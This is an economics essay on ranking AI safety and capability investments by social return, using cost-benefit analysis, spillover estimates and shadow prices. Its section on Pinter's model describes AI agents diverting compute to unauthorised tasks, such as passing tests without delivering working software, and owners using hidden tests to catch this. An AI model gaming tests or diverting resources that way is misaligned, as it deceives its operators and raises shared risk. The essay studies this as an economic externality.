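# Ranking AI safety and capability investments by social return, and whether shadow prices can value diffuse safety benefits

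## Private return, social return and the investments to be ranked

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for comparing projects. The analyst puts a money value on what everyone affected by a project gains or loses, adds up the values and subtracts the project's cost. Governments have used it for decades to choose between roads, dams and health programmes. Economists can also apply it to artificial intelligence, where private companies make most of the spending decisions and mostly choose projects that are profitable for them. The companies' accounts leave out much of the benefit and harm that their systems bring to other people.

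Safety research is hard to rank by social return. A company that learns how to stop AI systems from deceiving their operators bears the whole cost of the research, while the benefit is spread thinly over a very large number of people, some of them not yet born. No market sets a price for that benefit. When a market price is missing, economists can use a shadow price, which values a good by how much one more unit of it adds to social welfare. Whether such a price can be defined for safety research and whether it can be measured well enough to rank real projects are separate questions, because a well-defined price can still be impossible to estimate closely.

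### What competes for the money and the chips

Capability investment is spending to make AI systems more capable or to run more of them, including spending on training, research and data centres. Safety investment is spending meant to lower the chance or the size of harm from AI systems, through research, testing or monitoring.

Inside an AI company, safety and capability research draw on the same stock of chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a laboratory's computing power, or compute, among three uses. Some runs the models that answer customers' questions and write their code. Some goes to capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods. The rest goes to safety research. Gan assumes a starting split of 45 percent for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research, loosely guided by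 one company's accounts.

Outside the companies there are independent testers and public research programmes. One is *AI Forge*, which the American defence research agency DARPA runs with two civilian bodies. It invites university teams to work on interpretability (finding out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a system to its operator's intent) and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attacks).

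Many projects are both safety and capability investments. A technique that keeps an AI agent on its assigned task makes accidents less likely and also makes the agent easier to sell. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the American advocacy group ARI, asks Congress to fund "assurance" research. One benefit it lists, wider use of AI in high-risk parts of the economy and the government, would ordinarily count as a capability benefit.

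The overlap between safety and capability work can change a ranking. Gan simulated a regulator who must fix a rule for dividing compute before knowing how safety research works, and compared the resulting chance of catastrophe with what a fully informed regulator would have achieved. In the main case, the largest gap was 5.9 percentage points. Learning in advance whether safety work also advances capability closed the gap, but learning whether safety research was weakly productive did not reduce it. Safety work that also advances capability delays progress less and takes less from customers, so an informed regulator can allow more of it. The percentages depend on risks that Gan assumed, but analysts ranking projects should still enter each project's effects separately and ignore its label.

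### Private return and social return

The private return on an investment is what it earns for those who pay for it, net of its cost. The social return, also net of cost, is the gains minus the losses to everyone the investment affects, with the payers counted like anyone else.

Private and social returns differ because of external effects, which are gains or losses to people outside a transaction that its price does not reflect. When a company sells access to a coding model, the buyer's willingness to pay reflects the buyer's gain. But if an attacker uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the price does not reflect the hospital's loss.

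Some goods have almost entirely external effects. A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that no one can easily be stopped from using. A published test for dangerous behaviour fits this definition well, because any laboratory can run it and its inventor cannot collect a fee. ARI, which is lobbying for a bill, calls assurance science a collective good that the market will not supply fast enough. This claim is broader than the definition allows, because a company can exclude people by keeping a safety method secret or selling monitoring as a service.

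Not every company answers to its shareholders alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people materially affected by the company's conduct and against a stated public purpose. This duty does not specify how much profit the company should give up to prevent a dollar of harm to outsiders, and ranking investments requires that number.

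Deciding where the next dollar goes also requires the marginal return, which is the return on a small additional investment. Average returns can be badly misleading. Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That figure averages over all its compute, including the large part that served no customer, so it is a poor guide to what one more dollar would earn.

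Gan assumes that half of the safety learning at the starting allocation needs no dedicated compute, because a laboratory learns something just from studying its deployed models. The other half comes from the first 5 percent of compute. Under these assumptions, doubling the safety share to 10 percent raises total learning by only about a fifth, so the second 5 percent adds less than half as much as the first. A small safety budget alone is therefore weak evidence that the next safety dollar would do a great deal of good.

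### Two projects at $100 million each

A made-up example shows how much private and social returns can differ. A capability project and a safety project each cost $100 million. All amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| | Capability project | Safety project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | −100 | −100 |
| Return to the owner | +130 | +20 |
| Gain to users | +40 | 0 |
| Loss to rivals | −20 | 0 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | −60 | 0 |
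| Harm spared to others | 0 | +150 |
| **Private net** | **+30** | **−80** |
| **Social net** | **−10** | **+70** |

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of a $6 billion loss gives the $60 million in the table.

The owner would fund the capability project and drop the safety project, although society would do better with the opposite choice. If a government paid the safety project's owner $80 million, the owner would break even. The social return would still be $70 million because, leaving aside the cost of raising the tax, the payment only moves money from taxpayers to the owner.

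The owner can forecast the cost and the revenue from its own books, but the result also depends on the $60 million and the $150 million, which are estimates of harm that may never happen. If the expected harm from the capability project were $45 million, its social return would be +5. The safety project stops being worth its cost if the harm it prevents falls below $80 million, and it ranks behind the capability project below $70 million. An analyst could therefore overstate the safety benefit by a factor of nearly two and still rank the projects correctly, but overstating it by a factor of three would reverse the order.

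### Discounting, net present value and the benefit-cost ratio

The table treats every gain and loss as if it arrived today. Real projects pay off over years, and economists usually count a later dollar for less than a present one. A dollar invested now grows in the meantime, and people in the future will probably be richer, so that one more dollar will mean less to them. With a yearly discount rate r, an amount X that arrives in t years has a present value of X / (1 + r)^t. Net present value is the sum of all the discounted benefits minus all the discounted costs:

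NPV = Σ (benefits in year t − costs in year t) / (1 + r)^t

Suppose the $150 million of spared harm arrives only after 20 years and nothing else changes. At 3 percent a year, the rate Gan uses, the spared harm is worth about $83 million today, and the safety project's social return falls from +70 to +3. At 5 percent, it is worth about $57 million, and the social return falls to −23, below the capability project's −10. Raising the discount rate by two percentage points therefore reverses the ranking, even if beliefs about AI risk stay the same.

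A company typically discounts at the return its investors could get elsewhere, which tends to exceed the rates governments use for public projects, so distant safety benefits fall even lower in a private ranking. Companies still wait for large returns of their own. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, puts Amazon's free cash flow for one quarter of 2026 at minus $33.5 billion, after record capital spending.

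Analysts often also report a benefit-cost ratio, the present value of benefits divided by the present value of costs. A project with a ratio above one is worth doing. In the table, the social ratios are 0.9 for the capability project (90 divided by 100) and 1.7 for the safety project. A known weakness of the ratio is that it depends on how the analyst classifies losses. If the analyst counts the capability project's losses to rivals and outsiders as costs instead of subtracting them from benefits, its ratio rises to 0.94 (170 divided by 180), though its net present value is −10 either way.

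### Ranking under a fixed budget

With unlimited funds, society would carry out every project with a positive net present value and would not need to rank them. When projects compete for a fixed budget, society should rank them by net benefit per unit of the scarce resource.

Suppose the budget is $200 million. Project A costs all of it and has a net benefit of $100 million. Projects B and C cost $100 million each, with net benefits of $70 million and $60 million. If the analyst ranks by total net benefit, Project A comes first and society gains $100 million. But the net benefit per dollar spent is $0.50 for A, $0.70 for B and $0.60 for C, and funding B and C instead gains $130 million. Ranking by net benefit per dollar identifies the best set of projects when projects can grow or shrink. With big all-or-nothing projects, it can leave part of the budget unspent, and then the analyst has to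 compare combinations of projects.

The scarce resource may be compute rather than money. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes a business where "customer demand exceeds available compute". In that situation, projects should be ranked by net benefit per unit of compute. If project B needs 2 million chip-hours and project C needs 1 million, B yields $35 of net benefit per chip-hour and C yields $60, so C moves ahead of B.

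Gan applies the same logic to where extra safety compute should come from. Here the scarce resource is the services customers give up, and the benefit is a reduction in cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe summed over the period. Taking compute from customers reduces hazard by 0.084 per unit of lost services. Taking it from capability research reduces hazard by 0.062 per unit if all the chips that research eventually frees can serve customers, because slowing research then delays customers' access to those chips. If none of the freed chips can serve customers, the reduction rises to 0.111 and research becomes the better source.

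### How much goes to each kind of investment

The largest sums are in data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up four companies' capital spending plans for 2026, as of late October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, of which the companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September.

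This is a loose measure of capability investment. It covers everything the four companies build or buy for long-term use, whether or not it is for AI, although most of the third-quarter money went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua. It leaves out researchers' salaries and includes some chips that also run safety research. Adding the AI laboratories' own compute bills would double-count some spending, because the laboratories rent much of their capacity from these companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cites testimony by OpenAI's president that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure.

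The best figure on safety investment comes from one company and covers one week. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research during 13–20 July went to safety work, as Soni reported for Reuters in September 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so the estimate is low if such work deserves partial credit. Gan adds that the estimate relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like this one, but for now the figure is self-reported.

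Press accounts also give a second figure, 12 percent, but disagree about what it measures. Soni reports it as the safety share of research that AI systems carried out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of any kind. The figure is best left out of any ranking until Anthropic's definition settles which meaning is correct.

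Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use, and $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. If the 6 percent July share held for the whole half-year and applied to all of the $5.93 billion, safety compute would have cost about $360 million, or 4 percent of the total bill. Both assumptions are doubtful, because one week may be unusual and internal use includes much that is not research. The estimate also omits safety researchers' pay and does not cover other laboratories.

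Public and philanthropic money is even harder to measure. ARI describes philanthropic funding as limited but gives no sum, so the comparison has to treat this part of safety investment as an unknown amount. AI Forge offers university teams access to frontier-scale compute and models, which a tally of cash grants would miss. DARPA justifies the programme by pointing to low private returns. It says the research problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so industry underfunds them.

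The definitions also differ, so an analyst who added the three together would be summing different things. ARI's "assurance" covers hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, and customers already pay companies to reduce those. DARPA wants systems that work reliably in combat. Anthropic's 6 percent excludes work that serves safety and capability equally, and much of what ARI and DARPA want to fund might fall into that category.

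## External effects that separate the private from the social ranking

In the earlier example, the capability project's private and social returns differed because of a gain to users, a loss to rivals and an expected harm to outsiders. Other laboratories also learn from real AI projects, and some projects raise the chance of an accident that would hurt everyone. Economists can rarely measure these effects precisely, but they can usually tell whether each one raises or lowers the social return relative to the private return.

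### The sign of each effect

| Effect on others | Capability investment | Safety investment |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge spillovers | Positive, unless the knowledge helps others do harm | Positive |
| Users' gains above the price | Positive | Positive if users buy the safer product |
| Profit taken from rivals | Negative | Negative if safety wins customers |
| Harm to outsiders | Negative | Positive, because less harm occurs |
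| Shared catastrophic risk | Usually negative | Usually positive |

A knowledge spillover occurs when one project produces knowledge that others use without paying for it. A laboratory may publish a cheaper way to train models, or its researchers may take the idea to a competitor. The social return includes both the competitor's gain and any harm from its stronger models. Suppose the capability project also gave other laboratories knowledge worth $25 million to society. Its social return would rise from −$10 million to +$15 million, still well below the safety project's $70 million.

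Users gain whenever they pay less than a product is worth to them. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a coding assistant but pays $20 gains $30 a month. This gain does not appear in the seller's accounts, though it is not strictly an external effect because the buyer is a party to the sale.

The private return overstates the social return when some of the profit is taken from rivals. If a company's new model takes $100 million in sales from a rival's older model that was nearly as good, society gains only the small improvement in quality.

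Harm to outsiders and shared catastrophic risk differ mainly in scale. The victim of an ordinary accident can sometimes identify the company responsible and sue. The losses from a catastrophe could exceed what a company can pay, and its owners would bear only a tiny part of them. The word "usually" appears in the table because safety work can backfire. A safeguard that leads a company to release a dangerous model may cause more harm through the extra use than it prevents.

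When a company captures only part of a benefit, it invests too little in producing it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write this down for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and governments use to compare AI models. Let V(B) be the social value of benchmarks with validity B, I the money spent on keeping them valid, and C(I) its cost. Society should spend until

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I),

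where the left side is the benefit of one more dollar of investment and the right side is its cost. A private producer that captures a fraction α of the value stops at

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I).

Investment can fall short by a larger proportion than the share of the benefit that the producer fails to capture. Suppose spending I million dollars produces a social benefit of 20√I million, so that the best amount for society is $100 million. A producer that captures half of the benefit stops at $25 million, a quarter of that amount. Esposito and Zhang assume that the captured share, α, is below one, but they do not estimate it. Their data, from an expert-labour vendor called micro1, concern the scarcity of good test writers. The conclusion that producers underinvest therefore depends on the assumption, and the size of the shortfall is unknown.

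### Effects through prices and wages

When one company buys a very large number of chips, the price rises for every other buyer. Those buyers are outside the transaction, but what they lose on the chips they still buy, the chip makers gain. Economists call such external effects pecuniary and normally leave them out of a cost-benefit total, because they move money between groups without changing what the economy can produce. An accident or a new idea, by contrast, changes what people can produce or enjoy.

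The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose an AI system lowers call-centre workers' pay by $50 million, which their employers save. The two amounts cancel in a plain sum, but not if the analyst gives more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. With a weight of 1.5 for the workers and 1 for the employers, the change counts as a net loss of $25 million.

A government that could compensate the workers at no cost would do best to accept the more productive technology and pay them. In their work on steering technological progress, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that when compensation is costly or unavailable, society should favour innovations that raise the demand for labour, even if total output grows somewhat less.

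Price changes also matter when they worsen a decision that was already inefficient. Bruce Greenwald and Stiglitz showed in 1986 that this can happen widely in economies with missing markets or imperfect information. An analyst should then count the change in behaviour that the new prices cause, and separate it from the money that merely changes hands. AI agents that waste computing power are an example, as Pinter's model below illustrates.

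### Social returns to research in general

Economists have estimated the combined effect of spillovers and rivalry for research and development (R&D) across the whole economy. One firm's research can help firms that work on similar technology and take sales from firms that sell similar products. To separate these effects, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, followed American firms over time and measured how close they were in technology, based on the fields in which they patent, and in the markets where they sell. Some pairs of firms share a technology without competing for customers, so the spillover between them can be observed without the effect of rivalry.

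One difficulty with this method is that all the firms in a field may spend more on research because the field has become promising, and their results would then improve together even without spillovers. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that spillovers outweigh the losses to rivals and that the gross social return to R&D is at least twice the private return. Smaller firms produced lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches where few others can use what they learn.

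"Gross" means before subtracting the rate at which knowledge goes out of date, and subtracting it changes the ratio of social to private returns. If the gross private return is 20 percent, the gross social return is 40 percent and knowledge loses 15 percent of its value each year, the net returns are 5 and 25 percent, so the ratio rises from two to five.

An update, *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019), used three decades of data and estimated that social returns were about four times private returns. The working-paper version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, reported that the ratio of marginal returns rose from 3 to 4. Spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, so the ratio more likely rose because private returns fell than because other firms learned more.

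Social returns can also be estimated from economic growth rather than from individual firms. Suppose that research adds 1.5 percent a year to national income and that the country spends 3 percent of its income on research. If all research stopped for one year, income would be 1.5 percent lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the present value of that loss is 0.015 / 0.05, or 30 percent of one year's income, which is ten times the money saved. If research takes ten years to affect output, the ratio falls to about six.

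The inputs in this calculation are round numbers for illustration. The method counts spillovers between distant industries and excludes profits that firms take from each other. But it gives an average return, and the next research dollar may earn much less if several teams are already pursuing the same result.

*Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the spillover argument to call for more public AI research. The American government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while a national commission had recommended $16 billion. Private AI investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. CSIS names interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as fields that offer any one company little in the short term. The general evidence on spillovers supports public funding of research, but it cannot show whether an extra dollar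 would bring a higher social return if spent on interpretability or on faster chips.

### Why the average does not carry over to AI

Multiplying each AI project's private return by a fixed number, such as four, is useless for projects whose benefits go almost entirely to other people. In the earlier example, the safety project benefits society by $70 million, but its private return is −$80 million, so multiplying by four gives −$320 million. The same calculation turns the capability project's $30 million private return into $120 million, which puts it ahead of the safety project and leaves out the $60 million of expected harm.

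The firm studies are also poorly suited to this purpose because they measure only how research at one firm affects the performance of others. They don't record injuries to the public, and they cannot record a catastrophe that has never happened. A safety method that prevents a catastrophe might barely show in any firm's sales or productivity.

AI spending also differs from ordinary research spending. Much of it buys chips and buildings, and other companies learn much less from a second data centre full of the same chips than from a new training method. The evidence from tax incentives covers what happened when ordinary research became somewhat cheaper. Laboratories racing for the same customers may take more of their profit from each other than the typical firm does, in which case the average ratio would be too high for them.

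Epoch AI met a related problem in building *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation could change the economy. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses investments to maximise the discounted value of consumption. The planner counts every research spillover, whereas real companies capture only a fraction of the benefits, so the simulation would tend to overstate research and growth. To correct for this, Epoch AI added an optional setting called the "R&D wedge" (ξ). When ξ is above one, the planner treats each dollar of research as worth only 1/ξ dollars.

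The growth of hardware or software efficiency in GATE is proportional to I^λ, where I is research spending and λ measures how quickly returns diminish. With the wedge, the planner expects (I/ξ)^λ, so the return on one more dollar looks smaller by a factor of ξ^λ. If λ is 0.5, a wedge of 4 halves the apparent return, and producing a fourfold gap like the one in the R&D studies would take a wedge of 16. (GATE's printed formula for the marginal return omits a factor of 1/ξ. Without that factor, the wedge would not lower the apparent return at all when λ is one or less.)

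The planner invests too little as a result, and keeps to the original plan even when research turns out better than expected. Epoch AI calls the size of the wedge highly uncertain. The same wedge applies to hardware and software research, and it covers only the benefits that companies ignore. Harm to outsiders would need a separate term with the opposite sign.

### Why firms may build too much AI capacity

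*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) supplies a term of that kind. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that combine human labour with computing capacity controlled by an AI agent. The agent uses some of this capacity for useful work and may divert the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without delivering working software. Its objective is the firm's expected profit plus a score for the unauthorised task. The owner gets nothing from the score but cannot enforce a particular use of the capacity.

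Diversion also endangers other firms. If X is the total capacity that all agents divert, the probability of a common loss is

q = 1 − e^(−cX),

where c measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. A common loss destroys part of everyone's income.

Market prices limit diversion to some extent. When agents divert more, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to useful work. Common risk, by contrast, makes diversion relatively more rewarding, because it lowers the profit a firm can expect to keep but doesn't change the agent's score.

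An owner who installs more capacity takes wages and common risk as given. When all owners expand together, both change. Pinter splits the resulting gap between the social and private marginal benefits of capacity into three terms:

Gap = β(k₀ − μ) + β(k − k₀) + βq′(X)x log ρ

Here μ is the extra dividend, as a share of output, that a single owner expects from one more unit of capacity. When all firms expand, k₀ is the proportional rise in output if wages adjust but risk is held fixed, and k is the rise if risk also adjusts. x is the extra diversion per unit of capacity, ρ is the share of income that survives a common loss, and β is the weight on the future.

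- **The price term, β(k₀ − μ).** Expansion raises the demand for workers and therefore wages. Useful work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of the new capacity than any single owner expected.
- **The AI-incentive term, β(k − k₀).** The extra diversion raises common risk, which lowers the expected reward for useful work and causes still more diversion.
- **The direct-risk term, βq′(X)x log ρ.** People face a higher chance of losing part of their income. The term is negative because ρ is below one and its logarithm is therefore negative.

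Pinter points out that the higher wages in the price term only transfer income from owners to workers. The loss to society comes from the capacity that agents divert in response.

All three terms are negative in the one-sector model if agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong, so private firms install too much capacity. In Pinter's illustration, the private marginal benefit at the market's level of capacity is 0.200, equal to the marginal cost, while the social marginal benefit is 0.141. Welfare is highest with about 14 percent less capacity than the market installs.

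The result depends on the model's features. If owners commit to hiring workers before the agents act, the price term disappears, but the two risk terms remain negative. If owners could prevent all diversion, the whole gap would close. For some parameter values, the same economy also has several possible outcomes, because agents have more reason to divert when they expect widespread diversion. In one example, the economy can settle at about 3 percent or 87 percent diversion. It also has an unstable outcome at 35 percent, and at unstable outcomes a small increase in capacity raises welfare.

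To get realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity and that the probability of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. Common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. These numbers are weak evidence, because the low diversion comes mostly from the inputs the language models supplied, and two of the 36 scenarios they proposed imply loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent. The welfare figures above use Pinter's own illustrative values. Pinter's model is therefore more useful for identifying which effects separate private from social returns than for estimating their size.

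### When dearer compute helps

Pinter shows why a tax on capacity can fail to correct overbuilding by firms when there is more than one sector. Suppose consumers want software and devices together, and AI agents divert a lot of capacity in the software sector but hardly any in the device sector. Extra capacity in the device sector produces more devices and makes software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, useful software work becomes more profitable, and the software agents divert less.

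Device makers ignore this benefit because it arises in another industry, so they install too little capacity. In Pinter's numerical example, software agents divert about 61 percent of their capacity and device agents divert 0.25 percent. Adding a unit of software capacity raises total diversion by 0.634 units and lowers welfare, while adding a unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by 0.021 units and raises welfare. The price term accounts for about 94 percent of that welfare gain.

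A small charge on software capacity therefore raises welfare in the example, while a charge on device capacity lowers it. A common charge on both also raises welfare, but by less than a charge on software alone. Pinter then tried 27 combinations of the agents' reward weights. More device capacity raised welfare in 25 of them, though it reduced total diversion in only 14. If buyers can easily substitute one good for the other, however, cutting capacity raises welfare in any sector where agents divert.

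Dearer compute can also change how a developer divides its budget. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers racing to build a powerful system. Each one buys compute and splits it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt all of them:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

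safety = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

A and B are constants. "Safety" means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. The exponents α and β measure how safety and performance grow with compute.

Jensen and colleagues find that, with identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, doubling its compute lowers that chance to about 88 percent when θ is 1.5 and raises it to about 91 percent when θ is 0.5. A higher price makes developers buy less of both kinds of compute, so it makes a safe outcome more likely when θ is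 1.5 and less likely when θ is 0.5.

The effect of subsidising a single developer depends on the size of the subsidy. When θ is fairly high, a small subsidy can intensify the race and make a disaster more likely. A very large one puts the favoured developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety, and the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent. That conclusion assumes a fixed prize for winning. A developer that earned more from every further improvement would have less reason to slow down.

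Jensen and colleagues calculated the outcomes numerically but did not estimate θ from real systems. They note that researchers have much less evidence on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does. The effect of a compute tax on safety therefore depends on θ, which nobody has measured well.

### Who pays for safety

Safety spending can come from the same budget as capacity. In an extension of the one-sector model, Pinter lets owners buy verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to score well without doing the job. An owner who verifies more gets more useful work out of its agent. But if all owners verify more, they all produce more and compete for the same workers, which drives up wages, so each owner gains less than it expected. Owners would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk. When there is common risk, verification also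 makes a loss less likely, so the total effect on welfare can go either way.

Shifting a little money from capacity to verification is more likely to raise welfare. Firms then have less capacity, but their agents waste less of it, so useful output stays roughly the same. Diversion falls, which lowers common risk and raises welfare. A small safety investment can therefore outrank a small capability investment even when it is unclear whether society should spend more on safety in total.

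Another question is which company should pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms that use it in their products. The provider can make the model safer for all of them, and each firm can do further safety training for its own use. Accidents cost the firms money. They don't directly cost the provider anything, but it can charge more for a safer model.

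Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little, because bargaining over the access fee leaves it with only part of the benefit. Suppose the firms pay by subscription and also invest in safety themselves, the provider has half the bargaining power, and the value of its safety data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would jointly be willing to pay for more data, but they don't reach that deal by negotiating separately.

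The competing firms tend to err in the other direction. A safer product lowers a firm's costs and lets it take sales from rivals, so each firm invests more in safety than the industry as a whole would choose. When consumers' gains from cheaper products are also counted, the firms overinvest only if competition is strong enough. Under Tsoy's condition, two firms never overinvest, while ten firms do if their products are fairly close substitutes (above about 0.42 on a scale from zero to one).

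"Too much" has a narrow meaning here because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model covers only everyday failures such as toxic replies or bad advice. The model excludes catastrophic risk, where competing firms would have much less reason to protect outsiders.

An analyst should also check what a safety investment replaces. In the model, as long as the firms are doing their own safety training, they cut it back when the provider does more, and the final level of safety stays the same. The provider's investment then saves the firms money without preventing accidents. It makes the products safer only after it exceeds what the firms would have achieved by themselves. A legal minimum for the provider can raise safety beyond that point, but a very strict one could make the provider leave the market.

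### A ceiling on a firm's safety budget

How much a firm should spend on information security depends on how much of the loss from a breach it bears. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found in 2002 that, for the kinds of risk they studied, the best budget is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the firm would expect without protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the approach to spending on controls over what AI agents may do.

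One of the risk formulas that Gordon and Loeb used has the same mathematical form as Tsoy's accident costs. If a firm expects to lose E and spends z on protection, its remaining expected loss is

E / (1 + az)^b,

where a and b measure how well protection works. The firm chooses z to make the sum of this loss and its spending as small as possible. Whatever the value of a, the best budget cannot exceed a share (b/(1+b))^(1+b) of E. This share is 25 percent when b is 1, and it climbs towards 37 percent as b grows.

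Suppose an AI developer's system creates an expected loss of $2 billion, of which the developer bears $100 million. The developer's optimal safety budget is then at most $37 million, while the optimal budget for society, which bears the whole loss, is at most about $740 million. A developer that spends $37 million may therefore be managing its own risk well while neglecting most of the harm it could prevent.

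The best budget can be far below the ceiling. Suppose b is 1 and every $10 million of spending adds 1 to the denominator. The developer's best budget is then about $22 million and society's is about $131 million, compared with a ceiling of $740 million. Moving from the developer's budget to society's would cost $110 million and reduce society's expected loss by about $490 million. If protection hardly worked, the best budget would be zero for both.

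Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that cares only about its average result, makes a single spending decision and faces a loss of fixed size. They also assume that protection makes the loss less likely, with diminishing returns, and that attackers do not change their behaviour in response. The 37 percent limit can fail for other kinds of risk. If one safeguard removed the danger and anything less did nothing, a firm would be right to pay almost the whole expected loss for it.

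The share of the loss that a developer bears also depends on the law. Stricter liability or compulsory insurance would increase that share and, normally, the developer's best safety budget. But a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so its share shrinks as the possible catastrophe gets larger.

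## What a shadow price is and what it requires

A shadow price is what one more unit of a good is worth to society. A central analyst estimates shadow prices for the important goods, and the people who know a particular project use them to value its inputs and outputs. Dividing the work this way makes it possible to rank AI projects without tracing every consequence of each one through the whole economy, which no single office has enough information to do.

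Dreze and Stern (1987), in *The Theory of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, define the shadow price of a good as the total effect on social welfare of one more unit supplied by the public sector. Let z be the list of net amounts that the public sector supplies, with inputs as negative numbers, and let V*(z) be the highest social welfare the government can reach given z. The shadow price of good i is then the derivative

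ν_i = ∂V*/∂z_i.

A project is a small change dz in those amounts. Its shadow profit is the sum of ν_i × dz_i over all goods, and the project raises welfare if that sum is positive. "Total effect" covers everything that follows from the extra unit, including changes in wages, prices and tax revenue. For a small project, the sum therefore gives the same answer as comparing the whole economy with and without the project.

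### A fixed stock of chips

Suppose a country divides 100,000 AI chips between a capability programme and a safety programme. With x thousand chips, the capability programme produces a social benefit of 80√x million dollars a year, after subtracting harm to outsiders. With y thousand chips, the safety programme produces a social benefit of 60√y million dollars a year. A planner wants to maximise the total benefit subject to x + y = 100.

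The standard method adds the constraint to the objective with an unknown price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

L = 80√x + 60√y + λ(100 − x − y)

At the best allocation, one more chip adds the same benefit in either programme, so

40/√x = 30/√y = λ.

The solution is x = 64, y = 36 and λ = 5. Because λ is in millions of dollars per thousand chips, the shadow price is $5,000 per chip per year. As a check, the best division of N thousand chips yields a total benefit of 100√N million dollars, so raising the stock from 100,000 to 101,000 chips increases the total from $1,000 million to about $1,005 million.

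A third project needs 1,000 chips. It would produce $6.5 million of benefit and cost $2 million in staff and electricity, leaving $4.5 million to cover the chips. Long-term contracts fix the rent at $3,000 per chip, so at market prices the project makes a profit of $1.5 million. At the shadow price, its chips cost $5 million and it loses $0.5 million. The planner should reject it, because the two existing programmes would lose about $5 million of benefit by giving up the chips.

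The multiplier equals the shadow price here only because of how the constraint is written. If the planner wrote it as 2x + 2y = 200, the multiplier would be 2.5, even though the solution would be the same and one more chip would still add $5,000. Dreze and Stern therefore define shadow prices by their effect on welfare and treat multipliers as a convenient way to calculate them.

### Why planners replaced market prices

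Shadow prices became a practical tool in poor countries whose governments were building factories, dams and irrigation works. Partha Dasgupta, Stephen Marglin and Amartya Sen wrote *Guidelines for Project Evaluation* (1972) for UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development. Ian Little and James Mirrlees set out a rival method in *Project Appraisal and Planning for Developing Countries* (1974). Dreze and Stern later derived the main rules of both from one general theory, which shows the assumptions behind each rule.

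Wages were an obvious problem. Suppose a factory pays a farm worker $10 a day, and the output of the worker's family farm falls by $4. The factory's accounts show a cost of $10, but society has lost only $4 of output. The other $6 is a gain to the family. If market prices value the farm's output correctly, the Little-Mirrlees shadow wage is

m − b(w − m),

where m is the lost farm output, w is the wage and b is the net social value of one more dollar in the family's hands. The term is "net" because the family's extra spending uses up goods that others could have had. If the family is poor and b is 0.3, the shadow wage is $2.20. If the government badly needs the money for investment and b is −0.5, the shadow wage is $7.

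Hiring even an unemployed worker has a social cost, because the worker gives up leisure. If the worker would accept no less than $3 a day, and every dollar has equal weight, that cost is $3 a day.

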